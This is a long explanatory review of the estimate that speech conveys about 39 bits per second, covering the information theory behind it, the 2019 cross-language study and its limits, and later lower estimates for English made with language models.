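# The information rate of human speech: the estimate of 39 bits per second and its use in arguments about AI

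## How information in speech is measured

Human speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) calculated this average in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* from recordings of people reading aloud in 17 languages. The languages differ widely in syllables per second and in information per syllable, but much less in the product of the two, which is the information rate. A bit is the information a person gains on learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Thirty-nine bits are enough to pick one item out of about 550 billion equally likely ones.

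The estimate is used well outside linguistics, mainly because it allows speech and machines to be compared in the same units. *Human speech may have a universal transmission rate*, a 2019 news story from *Science*, put it at about twice the speed of Morse code. *Think Fast*, a 2025 announcement from the brain-implant maker Paradromics, rounds it to 40 bits per second and uses that as a benchmark to exceed. The company played tones to sheep, decoded them from the animals' brain activity, and reports a rate above 200 bits per second. The preprint behind the announcement, *SONIC*, makes the same comparison with speech. In psychology, *Professional or Amateur?*, a 2020 paper on working memory, gives the overall information rate of spoken languages as 35 to 40 bits per second, at about six syllables a second. It uses the syllable rate to calculate how many words the brain's short-term store for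 speech sounds has to produce.

AI researchers also debate how much a machine can learn from language alone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language conveys information too slowly and that machines also need something like vision. He calculates the rate from reading speed, not from the estimate of 39 bits per second.

*What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), a paper on how animal signals compare with speech, cites an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds and another, from different researchers, of about 13 at the level of words. The estimates can differ threefold because a figure in bits depends on both the speech itself and how well the person measuring it can predict what comes next.

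### Surprisal and entropy

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, tied information to probability: the less likely an event, the more an observer learns from it. The surprisal of an event x with probability p(x) is

surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x)

An event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of information, one with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and a certain event carries none. This quantity, called surprisal, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the event's probability, so the surprisals of independent events add when their probabilities multiply.

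Entropy is the average surprisal of the events that a source produces, with each event weighted by how often it occurs:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Trott, in *Do different languages really convey information at the same rate?*, a review of the 2019 study, illustrates this with toy languages of four words, A, B, C and D. In an even language each word has probability 0.25, so each carries 2 bits and the entropy is 2 bits per word. (Trott's post gives 1.39, which is the same quantity in natural logarithms.) In a lopsided language A has probability 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each. Hearing A then conveys only 0.23 bits, while each of the others conveys 4.32. The average is

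0.85 × 0.23 + 3 × 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.85 bits per word

The rare words are very informative, but they turn up too seldom to make up for all the predictable As.

To get from bits per word, or per syllable, to bits per second, one multiplies by speed:

information rate = bits per unit × units per second

*Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a press release on the study from the French research agency CNRS, compares 5 bits per syllable to a choice among 32 possible syllables and 8 bits to a choice among 256. These figures are equivalents, not counts of real syllables. English has almost 7,000 distinct syllables, which would carry nearly 13 bits each if they were all equally likely and came in random order. None of the 17 languages exceeds about 8 bits per syllable, because some syllables are far more common than others and each syllable helps predict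 the next.

### Imperfect models and missing context

The formula for entropy needs the true probabilities, and for a real language nobody has them. Researchers have a model, a set of estimated probabilities q(x), and what they can measure is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the events with the model's probabilities:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

Encoding the lopsided language as if it were the even one takes 2 bits per word, when an average of 0.85 would be enough. The opposite mistake wastes more bits: encoding the even language with the lopsided probabilities takes about 3.3 bits per word instead of 2. Cross-entropy, the average number of bits per word when encoding with a given model, is never below the true entropy, and equals it only when the model is exactly right.

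Context comes in through conditional entropy, the average surprisal that remains once some context c, such as the previous syllable, is known:

H(X | C) = −Σ p(c, x) log₂ p(x | c)

Suppose that in the even language, A or B always follows C or D, and C or D always follows A or B, with both options equally likely each time. All four words are still equally common, so an estimate based on single-word frequencies is still 2 bits per word. But a listener who remembers the previous word has only two possibilities for the next one, so the conditional entropy is 1 bit per word. At six words per second, the estimate would be 12 bits per second if it ignored context and 6 if it took context into account.

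Taking more context into account can never raise the average entropy over all contexts, though a particular context can leave a listener more uncertain than usual. Ignoring context means using one fixed set of probabilities in every situation, even though the true probabilities vary. Encoding with the wrong probabilities never takes fewer bits on average than encoding with the right ones, so an estimate that uses little context tends to overstate the entropy.

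Estimates of the information in written English have fallen over the decades because methods of prediction improved, not because the language became much more predictable. According to *Information Theory and Language*, a 2020 overview of research in the field, Shannon put English at 1.3 bits per character. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii later collected more than 100,000 guesses at the next character from 683 people and got about 1.4 bits, or 1.22 when they kept only the trials with the best guessing. Neural language models of the time gave estimates just above 1 bit.

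Coupé and colleagues used only the previous syllable as context, and only when it belonged to the same word. This makes their estimate too high, and they say that a longer context would refine it. Kamper (2026) points out in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* that they also computed the entropy on the same text that supplied their probabilities. This makes the estimate too low, because rare sequences in any finite text look more predictable than they are. For pairs of syllables in a large body of text, this error is probably smaller than the one from the missing context.

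### The choice of unit

The 2019 study counts syllables. It might have counted phones (single speech sounds) or words, and one might expect the result to depend on the choice. Kamper shows that under a perfect model it would not. Suppose that in some body of text "York" is the only word that ever follows "New". It seems wasteful to encode two words where one unit, "New York", would do. But the probability of a sentence is the same however one cuts it up:

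p(New York is …) = p(New) × p(York | New) × p(is | New York) × …
= p(New York) × p(is | New York) × …

When "York" is certain to follow "New", p(York | New) is 1 and the second word adds zero bits, so merging the two words doesn't change the total. The total also stays the same if "Jersey" sometimes follows "New", because p(New) × p(York | New) still equals p(New York). Longer units carry more bits each, but speakers produce fewer of them per second, so the information rate is unchanged.

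One condition is that each way of dividing up the speech must be recoverable from the others. Kamper therefore treats "two" and "too" as a single word, because they are identical in a transcription of sounds.

The equality does not hold for a real model, which has a limited memory and learns from a limited amount of text. Kamper's training material, 960 hours of English audiobooks, contains about 33 million phones of just 39 types, so it provides many examples of every type. But words average about three and a half phones, so a model that works with three phones at a time rarely takes in a whole word. A model that works with three words at a time takes in a much longer stretch of speech, but its vocabulary has 84,163 word types, and about a third of them occur only once in the collection, too seldom for any model to learn much about them. Kamper's models gave somewhat different rates for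 phones, syllables and words, and because the language was the same throughout, those differences reflect the models.

### Signal and meaning

These formulas do not take meaning into account. *On the information rate of speech communication* (Van Kuyk, Kleijn and Hendriks, 2017) restates Shannon's premise that meaning is irrelevant to the engineering problem. The relevant fact is that the message is selected from a set of possible messages.

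Researchers could in principle measure how far an utterance reduces a listener's uncertainty about what the speaker means. In practice they nearly always measure how probable the signal is among other possible signals, because signals are countable and meanings are hard even to define. Trott thinks most readers of the 2019 study misunderstand this point. The two measures can differ greatly. Syllables drawn at random from a dictionary would have a higher entropy than any real conversation but would convey nothing. A speaker's choice between "sofa" and "couch" adds bits to the count but hardly changes the message.

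Some measures come closer to meaning than the odds of one sound following another. Trott mentions work from 2017 in which Cohen Priva calculated how much a speech sound narrows down the word a speaker is about to produce. Meaning also affects the probabilities, since someone who follows the conversation can guess the next word better than someone who does not. Still, 39 bits per second is a rate for sequences of syllables, not for how fast ideas pass from one person to another. Kamper accepts the same limit on the rates in the 2026 paper and calls measuring the intended message "far less straightforward".

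### The older estimate of 50 bits per second

*Alternatives to speech in low bit rate communication systems* (Lopes and Aguiar, 2010) traces an estimate of 50 bits per second to studies from the 1950s and supports it with a simple calculation. English has about 40 phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. If all were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits, and speech at ten phonemes per second would carry 53 bits per second. With realistic phoneme frequencies, the result would be lower.

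Van Kuyk and colleagues do use measured frequencies and assume a faster rate of 12 phonemes per second, and they also reach about 50 bits per second. That implies roughly 4.2 bits per phoneme. The agreement is partly coincidental, since 4.2 bits per phoneme at ten phonemes per second would give only 42 bits per second.

Neither calculation uses context, so both should be too high, and Van Kuyk and colleagues say that accounting for dependencies between phonemes would lower the rate further. This may explain part of the difference between 50 and 39 bits per second, because a calculation based on syllables includes the regularities inside each syllable, and the 2019 study also includes the influence of the preceding syllable. Drawing further conclusions from the difference would be unwise because, as Kamper notes, the studies define the rate differently and use different data.

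All of these figures leave out how a person says something. Lopes and Aguiar observe that pace, pitch and volume carry information that the words usually omit, some of which a listener can understand without knowing the language. Van Kuyk and colleagues suggest that this information adds little per second because it changes slowly. They cite a 1950 estimate by the information theorist Robert Fano that everything specific to a speaker, such as age, accent and sex, amounts to about 30 bits. Spread over a minute of speech, that is half a bit per second.

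The argument is convincing for fixed traits, since a listener needs to learn them only once. It is weaker for tone of voice, because irony can come and go within a sentence. Van Kuyk and colleagues give no number for emotion or prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. In languages such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, pitch also distinguishes words, so Coupé and colleagues counted syllables that differ only in tone as different syllables.

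Estimates that start from the sound wave are far higher. Van Kuyk and colleagues cite two. One is 20,000 bits per second, based on the range of human hearing and how far speech must exceed noise for a listener. The other is Fano's 1,500, based on a simple model of how people produce speech. Fano suspected that the excess comes from differences in how people pronounce the same words, which are noise for the purpose of conveying those words. Van Kuyk and colleagues built a measurement on this idea. They aligned recordings of 36 people reading the same English text and treated what the voices had in common as the message and the rest as noise. The common part could carry at most about 100 bits per second. They attribute the remaining factor of two to their statistical model, which allows combinations of sounds that no human voice can produce. Because the method uses no phonemes or dictionary,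 it provides decent independent support for a rate in the tens of bits per second rather than the thousands.

Preserving the voice as well as the words takes more bits. In *Distinctive Feature Codec*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared systems that turn speech into tokens, the discrete symbols that an AI model reads, at rates from 95 to 4,000 bits per second. At 95 bits per second, more than twice the 2019 estimate of 39, speech-recognition software had a word error rate of 85 percent on the reconstructed audio. An established system had an error rate of about 8 percent at 500 bits per second and about 4 percent at 4,000. These are raw data rates, which depend on the number of symbols available, much like the figure of 5.3 bits for 40 equally likely phonemes. The entropy of the tokens would be lower wherever a system uses some symbols more than others.

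## The 2019 study of 17 languages

### Seven languages in 2011

Two of the four researchers who conducted the 2019 study had already made a smaller comparison. In *A cross-language perspective on speech information rate* (2011), Pellegrino, Coupé and Marsico asked whether people speak more slowly in languages whose syllables convey more information. They compared English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Spanish, using translations of the same short texts.

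"A Cross-Language Perspective on Speech Information Rate", a 2011 paper, measured density by comparing syllable counts for the same texts in different languages, without using probabilities. If a text means the same in every language, a language that needs fewer syllables for it must convey more with each one. Vietnamese was the standard, so a language that needs twice as many syllables has a density of 0.5. Multiplying density by syllables per second gives the speed at which speakers get through the same content, relative to Vietnamese but not in bits.

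Pellegrino's lecture slides, *Syllabic Information Rate* (2012), report a correlation of −0.93 between density and speed, based on about three hours of recordings by 62 speakers. Mandarin speakers produced 34 percent fewer syllables per second than Spanish speakers, but their syllables were 49 percent denser, so the information rates differed by only 4 percent. But Pellegrino said that the information rate "is not constant", because Japanese and English showed significant differences. According to the abstract of the 2011 paper, too, the trade-off does "not necessarily lead to a constant information rate".

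In a sample of seven languages, one unusual language can produce much of a trend. Pellegrino had presented an early version of the work in 2007. Rob Malouf noted, in a comment on it in Language Log's *Speech rate and per-syllable information across languages*, that most of the languages have relatively little morphology (such as prefixes and endings). Japanese is the exception, and Malouf thought the trends would be much less dramatic without it.

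### Syllables per second

For the larger study, Coupé and colleagues used recordings of 170 adults, about ten per language and half of them women. Most were students or worked at academic institutions. The 15 texts, translated from British English, were three to five sentences long. Some were requests for information over the phone and others were stories. Participants read each text once silently and then at least twice aloud at their normal pace, and the researchers analysed the second or third reading aloud. Some people did not read every text, so there were 2,265 recordings in total, with about 240,000 syllables.

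The researchers calculated the speech rate of each recording by removing all pauses longer than 150 milliseconds and dividing the number of syllables in the text by the remaining duration. The figure of 39 bits per second therefore applies only while someone is producing speech, and a minute of ordinary talk, which includes hesitations, contains less than 2,340 bits (60 × 39).

The researchers counted syllables as a dictionary gives them, so "probably" counted as three even if the speaker said "probly". This also raises the calculated rate. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* found that people reading aloud in English, French and Spanish generally produced substantially fewer audible syllables than the written text contains.

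Coupé and colleagues defend the dictionary count by arguing that it covers the syllables a speaker encodes and a listener could recover. They also cite research on German in which the dictionary count hardly differed from the count of audible syllables when people spoke clearly. They could not check this in their own recordings because automatic methods for counting audible syllables did not work reliably across languages.

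### Bits per syllable

Fifteen short texts are far too few for estimating how often thousands of different syllables occur. The researchers therefore took the probabilities from large, separate collections of written text, which they transcribed into sounds and divided into syllables, mostly by computer. They defined the information density of a language as

ID = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / p(x)]

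This is the conditional entropy of syllables, where the fraction is the probability of syllable y after syllable x. At the start of a word, x is a marker for "no previous syllable", because some of the collections were lists of words and their frequencies, not running text.

Using only the previous syllable in the same word as context may not affect all languages equally. Knowing that syllable lowers the entropy more in languages whose morphology binds syllables tightly together. In a language of short words, more syllables begin a word, and the method gives them no context even though the sentence may make them easy to guess. The method could therefore overstate density more for Vietnamese than for Basque.

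Vietnamese has the highest density of the 17 languages, at 8.0 bits per syllable, and Basque the lowest, at 4.8. Pellegrino sent the average speech rates to Jerry Packard, who posted them in a comment on Language Log's *Fast talking* (2024). Multiplying gives

Vietnamese: 8.0 bits per syllable × 5.30 syllables per second ≈ 42.4 bits per second
Basque: 4.8 bits per syllable × 7.54 syllables per second ≈ 36.2 bits per second

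Vietnamese syllables carry 67 percent more information than Basque syllables, but Basque speakers produce 42 percent more syllables per second, so the information rate of Vietnamese is only 17 percent higher. Other pairs are closer, such as Vietnamese and Spanish, which *Natural History* puts at about 42 bits per second each. The gap between English and Basque is wider. *Human speech may have a universal transmission rate* gives English just over 7 bits per syllable, which at 6.34 syllables per second comes to about 45 bits per second, more than a fifth above the Basque rate.

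### How constant is the rate?

Across all the recordings, the information rate averages 39.15 bits per second (standard deviation 5.10) and the speech rate averages 6.63 syllables per second (standard deviation 1.15). The two spreads can be compared using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It is 13.0 percent for information rate, modestly lower than the 17.3 percent for speech rate.

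These figures mix differences between languages with differences between people. The slowest speaker averaged about 4.3 syllables per second and the fastest 9.1. Coupé and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the sources of variation. The table gives the standard deviation for each source, with its size relative to the overall average in brackets.

| Source of variation | Speech rate (syllables per second) | Information rate (bits per second) |
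|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.87 (13%) | 3.10 (8%) |
| Speaker | 0.57 (9%) | 3.39 (9%) |
| Text | 0.11 (2%) | 0.66 (2%) |

The method cannot reduce the relative differences between speakers of the same language, because it multiplies all their speech rates by the same number, the language's information density. Someone who talks 20 percent faster than another speaker of the same language therefore gets an information rate 20 percent higher. Only the differences between languages can shrink, and they fall from about 13 to about 8 percent.

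The languages were significantly more alike in information rate than in speech rate, according to permutation tests, which compare the observed result with random reshufflings of the data. But a standard deviation of 3.10 bits per second means that roughly a third of languages would fall outside the range from 36 to 42 bits per second. The paper claims only that the rates are similar, and "constant" is too strong a word.

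The study also compares averages over whole texts, not the flow of information from moment to moment. The separate uniform information density hypothesis is that speakers smooth out peaks and troughs in information within an utterance. Coupé and colleagues say they take a different perspective, and their averages would be the same whether the flow was smooth or uneven. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* applies the figure of 39 bits to all human languages but expresses doubt that speech has a constant rate, since the rate depends on why, when and how people communicate.

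### A trade-off based on 17 cases

Speech rate and information density have a correlation of −0.71. The paper reports a probability of less than one in a thousand trillion that so strong a correlation would appear by chance, which overstates the evidence. Thousands of recordings help to establish how fast people speak each language, but there are still only 17 values of density. With 17 independent pairs of numbers, a correlation this strong would arise by chance between one and two times in a thousand. Seven of the languages are Indo-European, so there are effectively fewer than 17 independent pairs.

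The trade-off is still unlikely to be due to chance. *Speaking Rate, Information Density, and Information Rate in First-Language and Second-Language Speech* (Bradlow, 2019) found it again in recordings of the fable "The North Wind and the Sun" in 11 languages. Like the 2011 study, it measured density by the number of syllables needed for the same text.

In the 2019 data, each additional bit per syllable goes with 0.89 fewer syllables per second. To keep the information rate at 39.15 bits per second, speakers would have to slow down by about 1.3 syllables per second as density rises from 5 to 6 bits per syllable, and by about 0.93 as it rises from 6 to 7. On this straight-line estimate, slower speech offsets higher density almost completely among the denser languages but only partly among the less dense ones.

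### Do the bits track meaning?

Coupé and colleagues compared their densities with the older measure, the number of syllables each language needs for the same texts. The correlation was 0.91, so languages with less predictable syllables tend to need fewer of them to express the same thing. This is impressive because one measure comes from the statistics of large written collections and the other from 15 translated texts. It is also the best available answer to Trott's complaint that the study measures the probability of signals instead of meaning.

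However, a high correlation shows only that the two measures rise together, not that they rise in the same proportion, and an information rate depends on proportions. If one measure doubles from the lightest language to the densest while the other grows by half, the two can correlate perfectly and still produce rates that vary by different amounts. Japanese stood out significantly in 2011, but in the later study its rate was about 40 bits per second, close to the average, based on about 5 bits per syllable and 8.03 syllables per second. The change of measure may partly explain the difference.

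### Long syllables and large inventories

The trade-off could also come partly from using the syllable as the unit of measurement. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *A surprisal-duration trade-off across and within the world's languages*, point out that a language that allows complex syllables, such as "strength", has more possible syllables, which makes each one harder to predict on average. Complex syllables also take longer to say. Syllables that carry more information would then be spoken more slowly because they contain more sounds, even if speakers weren't adjusting their speed to a limit in the brain.

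Coupé and colleagues chose syllables because speakers in casual conversation drop whole syllables less often than single sounds, and because research on the brain suggests that the rhythm of syllables is central to understanding speech. Neither reason answers the objection about syllable length, nor does the correlation of 0.91, because both measures are calculated per syllable. A study by Pimentel and colleagues is more helpful because it used single sounds and allowed for the fact that some inherently take longer. In Bible recordings from 600 languages, speakers still produced sounds faster on average in languages where those sounds were less surprising. This suggests a trade-off that syllable length does not explain, though it is still unclear how much of the 2019 result is due to syllable length.

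Trott asks whether speech rate depends on how predictable a language's syllables are or only on how many distinct syllables it has. The two explanations often lead to the same prediction, as with Japanese, which has 643 distinct syllables in the 2019 data, and English, which has 6,949. Trott suggests comparing languages that have the same number of distinct syllables but different entropies.

Pellegrino's 2012 slides can be used for a rough version of this test, because they list the number of syllables in 12 languages and the syllables' entropy, calculated without context. Mandarin has 1,191 syllables and an entropy of 8.56 bits. Spanish has more syllables, 1,593, but an entropy of only 7.70 bits, because its speakers use them less evenly. Mandarin speakers are much slower, at 5.86 syllables per second compared with 7.73 for Spanish, as one would expect if predictability matters. Basque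 and Spanish fit less well, because Spanish speakers are slightly faster even though Spanish has the higher entropy and the two inventories are almost the same size.

Speech rates are available for 11 of the 12 languages. Across these 11, speech rate has a correlation of about −0.81 with entropy and −0.54 with the logarithm of the number of syllables. Without Mandarin, the correlations are about −0.83 and −0.87, so the apparent advantage of entropy depends on Mandarin, and Trott's question remains open.

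### Reading aloud

People rarely talk the way they read a rehearsed text. Coupé and colleagues chose reading because fast speakers tend to say less informative things in free conversation, which would have made it hard to separate differences in content from differences between languages. They argue that the results should carry over to any situation in which listeners have to decode the words correctly. As evidence, they point out that the choice of text had little effect, since speakers kept much the same pace when reading phone requests as when reading stories.

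That evidence is weaker than it looks, since all 15 texts were written in advance and read aloud in the same setting. The researchers expect the trade-off to weaken gradually as speech becomes more informal and listeners rely more on context. They later listed the use of read speech as a limitation and studied natural speech. In *Trade-offs between information and speech rate in naturalistic speech* (2024), Coupé, Oh and colleagues found a clear trade-off between density and speed in 36 languages, mostly in people telling stories. This supports the trade-off in speech that isn't read aloud, but they measured density relative to English and gave no new figure in bits per second.

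### Languages from two continents

The 17 languages belong to nine families, all from Europe and Asia. Trott notes that the sample has no languages from the Niger-Congo family, such as Swahili and Yoruba, or from Afro-Asiatic, such as Arabic. In the comments on Language Log's *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019), Ambarish Sridharanarayanan adds that all the Indo-European languages in the sample are European, and all but one are from Western Europe. Another commenter, R. Fenwick, would like the study to include Navajo, whose verbs carry a lot of meaning, and the languages of the north-west Caucasus.

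The study justifies its sample by the variety of sound systems. The languages have from 25 to more than 40 phonemes, from zero to six tones, and very different syllable inventories. This is a good justification if syllable structure is what matters for the trade-off, but it is less convincing for the claim that all languages share a preferred rate, since related and neighbouring languages can resemble each other for historical reasons. Pellegrino's slides show that the team had been working on Wolof, a Niger-Congo language of West Africa, with eight speakers, but it is not among the 17. The 2024 study covers six continents and partly fills the gap.

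A much larger comparison, Aceves and Evans's *Human Languages with Greater Information Density Increase Communication Speed* (2021), covered 998 languages and reports that they differ widely in communication speed, with information communicated faster in denser ones. It measured density in written words and parts of words instead of syllables. Koplenig (2024), in *Corpus size strongly matters*, reanalysed the data and argues that the size of the text collections affects the results, which Aceves and Evans had denied. The 2021 finding is a reason for caution about a universal rate, but it is not strong enough to overturn the trade-off.

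### Why the rates might be similar

Coupé and colleagues explain the pattern by the problems that either extreme would cause. If a dense language were spoken quickly, speakers would have to plan and pronounce rare, complex syllables at speed, and listeners might not keep up. Speaking a less dense language slowly would make every turn in a conversation longer, and both speakers and listeners would have to hold more syllables in memory for the same content.

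There is decent evidence for a limit on listening. In experiments with American English, listeners could follow at most about 9 syllables per second and were most comfortable at around 4.5. But these experiments varied the speed within one language, so they don't show whether the limit is on syllables or on information. *Beyond acoustics* (2024) reports evidence that it is on information. Sped-up sentences are harder to understand when they contain more unexpected words, and the rate at which those words arrive affects comprehension independently of the speed of sounds and syllables. This shows that information can overload a listener, but not that the overload begins near 39 bits per second.

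Bart de Boer, who studies the evolution of language, thinks the bottleneck is in the speaker. In *Human speech may have a universal transmission rate*, he points out that people can listen to recordings at about 120 percent of normal speed without trouble, so the slow part must be putting ideas together. The listening evidence is a fair objection to a hard limit on listening at 39 bits per second. But his explanation fits the 2019 data poorly, because the participants were reading texts they had already practised and had no ideas to put together. A limit on planning could still have shaped the pace that people learn in conversation and keep when they read, but the recordings cannot show this, and Coupé and colleagues say their material is unsuitable for studying planning.

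"Different languages, similar encoding efficiency" describes 39 bits per second as an "attractor", a value towards which languages drift and around which they vary, rather than a fixed limit. It compares this to a valley with gentle slopes, where individual speakers can be well away from the bottom. An attractor fits the spread in the data better than a ceiling, which would explain why nobody goes faster but not why languages don't go slower.

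Trott objects to calling the rate "optimal", a word used in both the paper and the CNRS press release. A narrow spread of rates does not show that the middle is best. Thai has a typical rate about one standard deviation below the average, and there is no reason to think it serves its speakers worse than English. The paper partly supports this objection, since it also describes the valley as an example of "good-enough" control, an alternative to optimal control in biology. "Good enough" is the better description, because the study measured how fast people speak but did not test how well listeners understood them at different rates.

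The attractor idea predicts that if sound changes made a language's syllables carry more or less information, its speakers would gradually slow down or speed up to compensate. The 2019 study could not test this because it measured each language at only one point in time. It did test whether the information rates cluster around a single peak, as one would expect with a single attractor, but the statistical tests gave conflicting results.

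## Later estimates from language models, conversations and more languages

The 2019 method of counting syllables in text doesn't work for long contexts, because most long sequences occur once or never. Language models avoid this problem by learning to predict the next word from hundreds of earlier ones, and estimates made with them for English speech are well below 39 bits per second.

### Conversation

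Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, measured the information rate of spontaneous talk in 1,469 English conversations from the CANDOR corpus of recorded video calls. The automatic transcripts kept fillers such as "um". They drew random twelve-word stretches and used Open Llama, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to calculate each word's surprisal given the preceding 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which is more than half a minute of speech. In the 54,958 stretches where one person spoke without interruption, the average was 4.04 bits per word and 13.21 bits per second, which implies about 3.3 words per second. Doubling the context or switching to other models of similar size made little difference.

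Much of what people say in these calls is easy to predict. More than a tenth of the words carry less than half a bit each, and "um", "uh" and "like" make up 6 percent of the speech. Context also makes rare words less surprising, such as "protein" after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy".

Bergey and DeDeo call their estimate an upper bound. An imperfect model's cross-entropy is never below the true entropy, and none of the models they tried was trained purely on conversation. Listeners can also see gestures and facial expressions, which can make the next word easier to guess but are missing from the transcript.

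The figure of 13 bits per second is a safe upper bound on the entropy of the words given their context, since a better predictor could only lower it. It is a less safe bound on how much a real listener learns, because the model may predict conversation better than people do, for instance if listeners stop paying attention. By 2020, neural models already predicted written English better than people did, but those people could not see a speaker's face, so it is hard to say which would predict conversation better.

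The rate also varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 bits per second, more than a third of the average. This is partly because each measurement covers only twelve words, which take less than four seconds to say. Bergey and DeDeo stress that they measured an average for casual talk, not a limit on how much speech can convey.

Speakers adjust their timing to the content. A word that lasts 100 milliseconds longer than average carries about 0.55 bits more. This is partly because rare words tend to be long, but people also say the same word more slowly where it is less expected. Speakers also use fillers to delay words that carry more information. A word that follows "um", "uh" or "like" carries about 1.7 bits more than it otherwise would. Listeners may help to regulate the rate too, since surprisal falls in the words before a listener says "yeah" or "mhmm", then rises above its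 usual level. Still, differences in word duration account for only about a tenth of the variation in surprisal, so speakers are far from keeping the rate constant.

### Audiobooks

After training his models on audiobooks, Kamper tested them on another 5.4 hours of recordings by 40 readers. His main model was a small transformer, the standard type of neural network for language, with about 20 million parameters. It gave 28.07 bits per second for words and 29.56 for phones. Adding 5,000 frequent word combinations, such as "on the other side of the", to the vocabulary worsened the word result to 29.27. A simpler model that predicted each word from the previous two gave 31.05.

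Kamper also tested how much further a better model could lower the rate, using two Qwen2.5 models trained on about 18 trillion tokens of text. These models work with ordinary spelling, for which his small transformer had given 27.48 bits per second. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave 25.90, and the one with 3 billion gave 25.26. The larger model was about 150 times the size of Kamper's transformer and had far more training, but it lowered the estimate by only 8 percent.

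The rates for spelling and for sounds are not strictly comparable, because spelling distinguishes words that sound alike and the transcriptions of sounds distinguish the two pronunciations of "the".

### Why the estimates for English differ

Both later studies used only English, for which the 2019 figures give about 45 bits per second. Their estimates of 28 and 13 bits per second should therefore be compared with 45 rather than 39.

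Kamper's 960 hours of training recordings contain 13.0 million syllables and 9.4 million words, or 3.8 syllables and 2.7 words per second. These figures are used in the table to put all three studies on the same scale. The estimates for conversation use the audiobooks' ratio of syllables to words, but conversational words are probably a little shorter, which would mean fewer syllables per second and more bits per syllable.

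| English speech | Syllables per second | Bits per syllable | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts read aloud (2019 study) | 6.3 | 7.1 | 45 |
| Audiobooks (Kamper) | 3.8 | 7.4 | 28 |
| Conversation (Bergey and DeDeo) | 4.5 | 2.9 | 13 |

On these figures, the whole difference between 45 and 28 bits per second comes from timing. The 2019 speech rates leave out pauses. Kamper divides by the duration of the data and doesn't mention removing pauses, so his rate almost certainly includes silence. The 2019 participants had also practised their short texts, and may simply have read faster. If Kamper's readers had produced 6.3 syllables per second, his estimate would have been about 47 bits per second.

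The audiobooks have slightly more bits per syllable even though Kamper's model uses much more context, which lowers the number. Books' large and varied vocabulary raises it, and so does testing the models on speech they had not trained on, which avoids the underestimate in the 2019 method. These effects seem roughly to cancel out. The calculation assumes that Kamper's durations include silence. If they don't, his syllables came faster and carried fewer bits each, and context explains more of the gap.

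The rate was 13 bits per second in conversation and 28 in audiobooks because each word in conversation carried only about 4 bits, compared with about 10 in the audiobooks, or 9 with the largest Qwen model. Pauses don't explain the difference, since the people in conversation spoke more words per second than the audiobook readers. Bergey and DeDeo attribute the gap between their estimate and the 2019 one to context, but that can't be the full explanation, because Kamper's models use context too and his rates are about twice as high as theirs.

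The material probably accounts for most of the rest. Authors choose and revise their words, and audiobooks have few of the fillers and stock phrases that make casual talk predictable. The models also received different context. Bergey and DeDeo always gave theirs the preceding part of the same conversation, while Kamper placed a standard sample of text before each test utterance, so the Qwen models apparently had to predict it without the preceding part of the book. Neither study scored the other's kind of material, so how much each difference contributes is still unknown.

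### Sounds and words

Moore (2025) suggests in *What Needs to be Known* that 39 bits per second is the rate for sounds and 13 the rate for words. If so, both figures could be true of the same speech.

Kamper's results are strong evidence against this. His phones and words come from the same recordings, and their information rates differ by about 5 percent, not by a factor of three. With a perfect model, the rates would be equal. The 2019 study didn't measure fine phonetic detail either. It used the dictionary forms of syllables, which add no information to the words because anyone who knows the words can look them up.

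Separate levels do make sense when researchers deliberately limit what each measure takes into account. *Beyond acoustics* distinguishes the syllabic information rate from a lexical one based only on how common each word is, so "persiflage" counts as more surprising than "the" in every context. This is useful for studying why fast speech is hard to follow, but Bergey and DeDeo's figure does depend on context.

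### More languages

None of this shows whether rates are similar across languages. Several larger comparisons are relevant to that question, and the best evidence is for a trade-off, not a constant rate.

The 600-language study by Pimentel and colleagues averaged about 20 hours of speech per language. They criticised the 2019 study for using no context from before the current word, whereas their own neural model could use everything earlier in the sentence. Besides the trade-off between languages, they found a trade-off within 319 individual languages, in which people took longer over more surprising sounds. No language showed the opposite. Their transcriptions were automatic and often rough, but 23 of the 29 languages in a smaller set with better transcriptions showed the effect.

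The effect is small, though. Between languages, each additional bit of surprisal goes with about 1.5 milliseconds of extra duration, whereas a constant rate of 39 bits per second would require about 26 milliseconds (1/39 of a second). The study doesn't support a constant rate, although this comparison may understate how much languages compensate. Pimentel and colleagues controlled for each sound's identity and its position in the word, so their estimate leaves out any compensation that comes from using more of the sounds that take longer.

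Aceves and Evans's *Human Languages with Greater Information Density Increase Communication Speed* seems to contradict the idea that languages share one information rate. They encoded translations of the same texts, giving common words short strings of 0s and 1s and rare words long ones. They call a language dense if its version needs few bits, whereas in the 2019 study a dense language has many bits per syllable. They then compared the lengths of audio Bibles in 265 languages. For each percentage point that a language's encoded text was shorter, relative to English, its recording was about 0.84 points shorter.

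Speakers of some languages get through the same text sooner, so content per second is not constant. But recording time falls almost in proportion to the number of bits, so the number of bits per second hardly changes on average. Aceves and Evans had predicted this result by comparing speech to a channel with a fixed bandwidth.

The study is weak evidence for either interpretation. Koplenig found that in translations of the New Testament, its density measure has a correlation of −0.92 with the number of words in the text. He reanalysed another of the study's findings, that denser languages pack the meanings of their words more closely together, and that correlation fell from 0.71 to −0.23 once he held text length constant. He did not retest the result about speed, but the same problem could affect it. That result may largely mean that translations with more words take longer to read aloud,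 which would be true with or without a limit on information. The study also had only one recording per language, and in the 2019 data speakers of the same language differed about as much as languages did.

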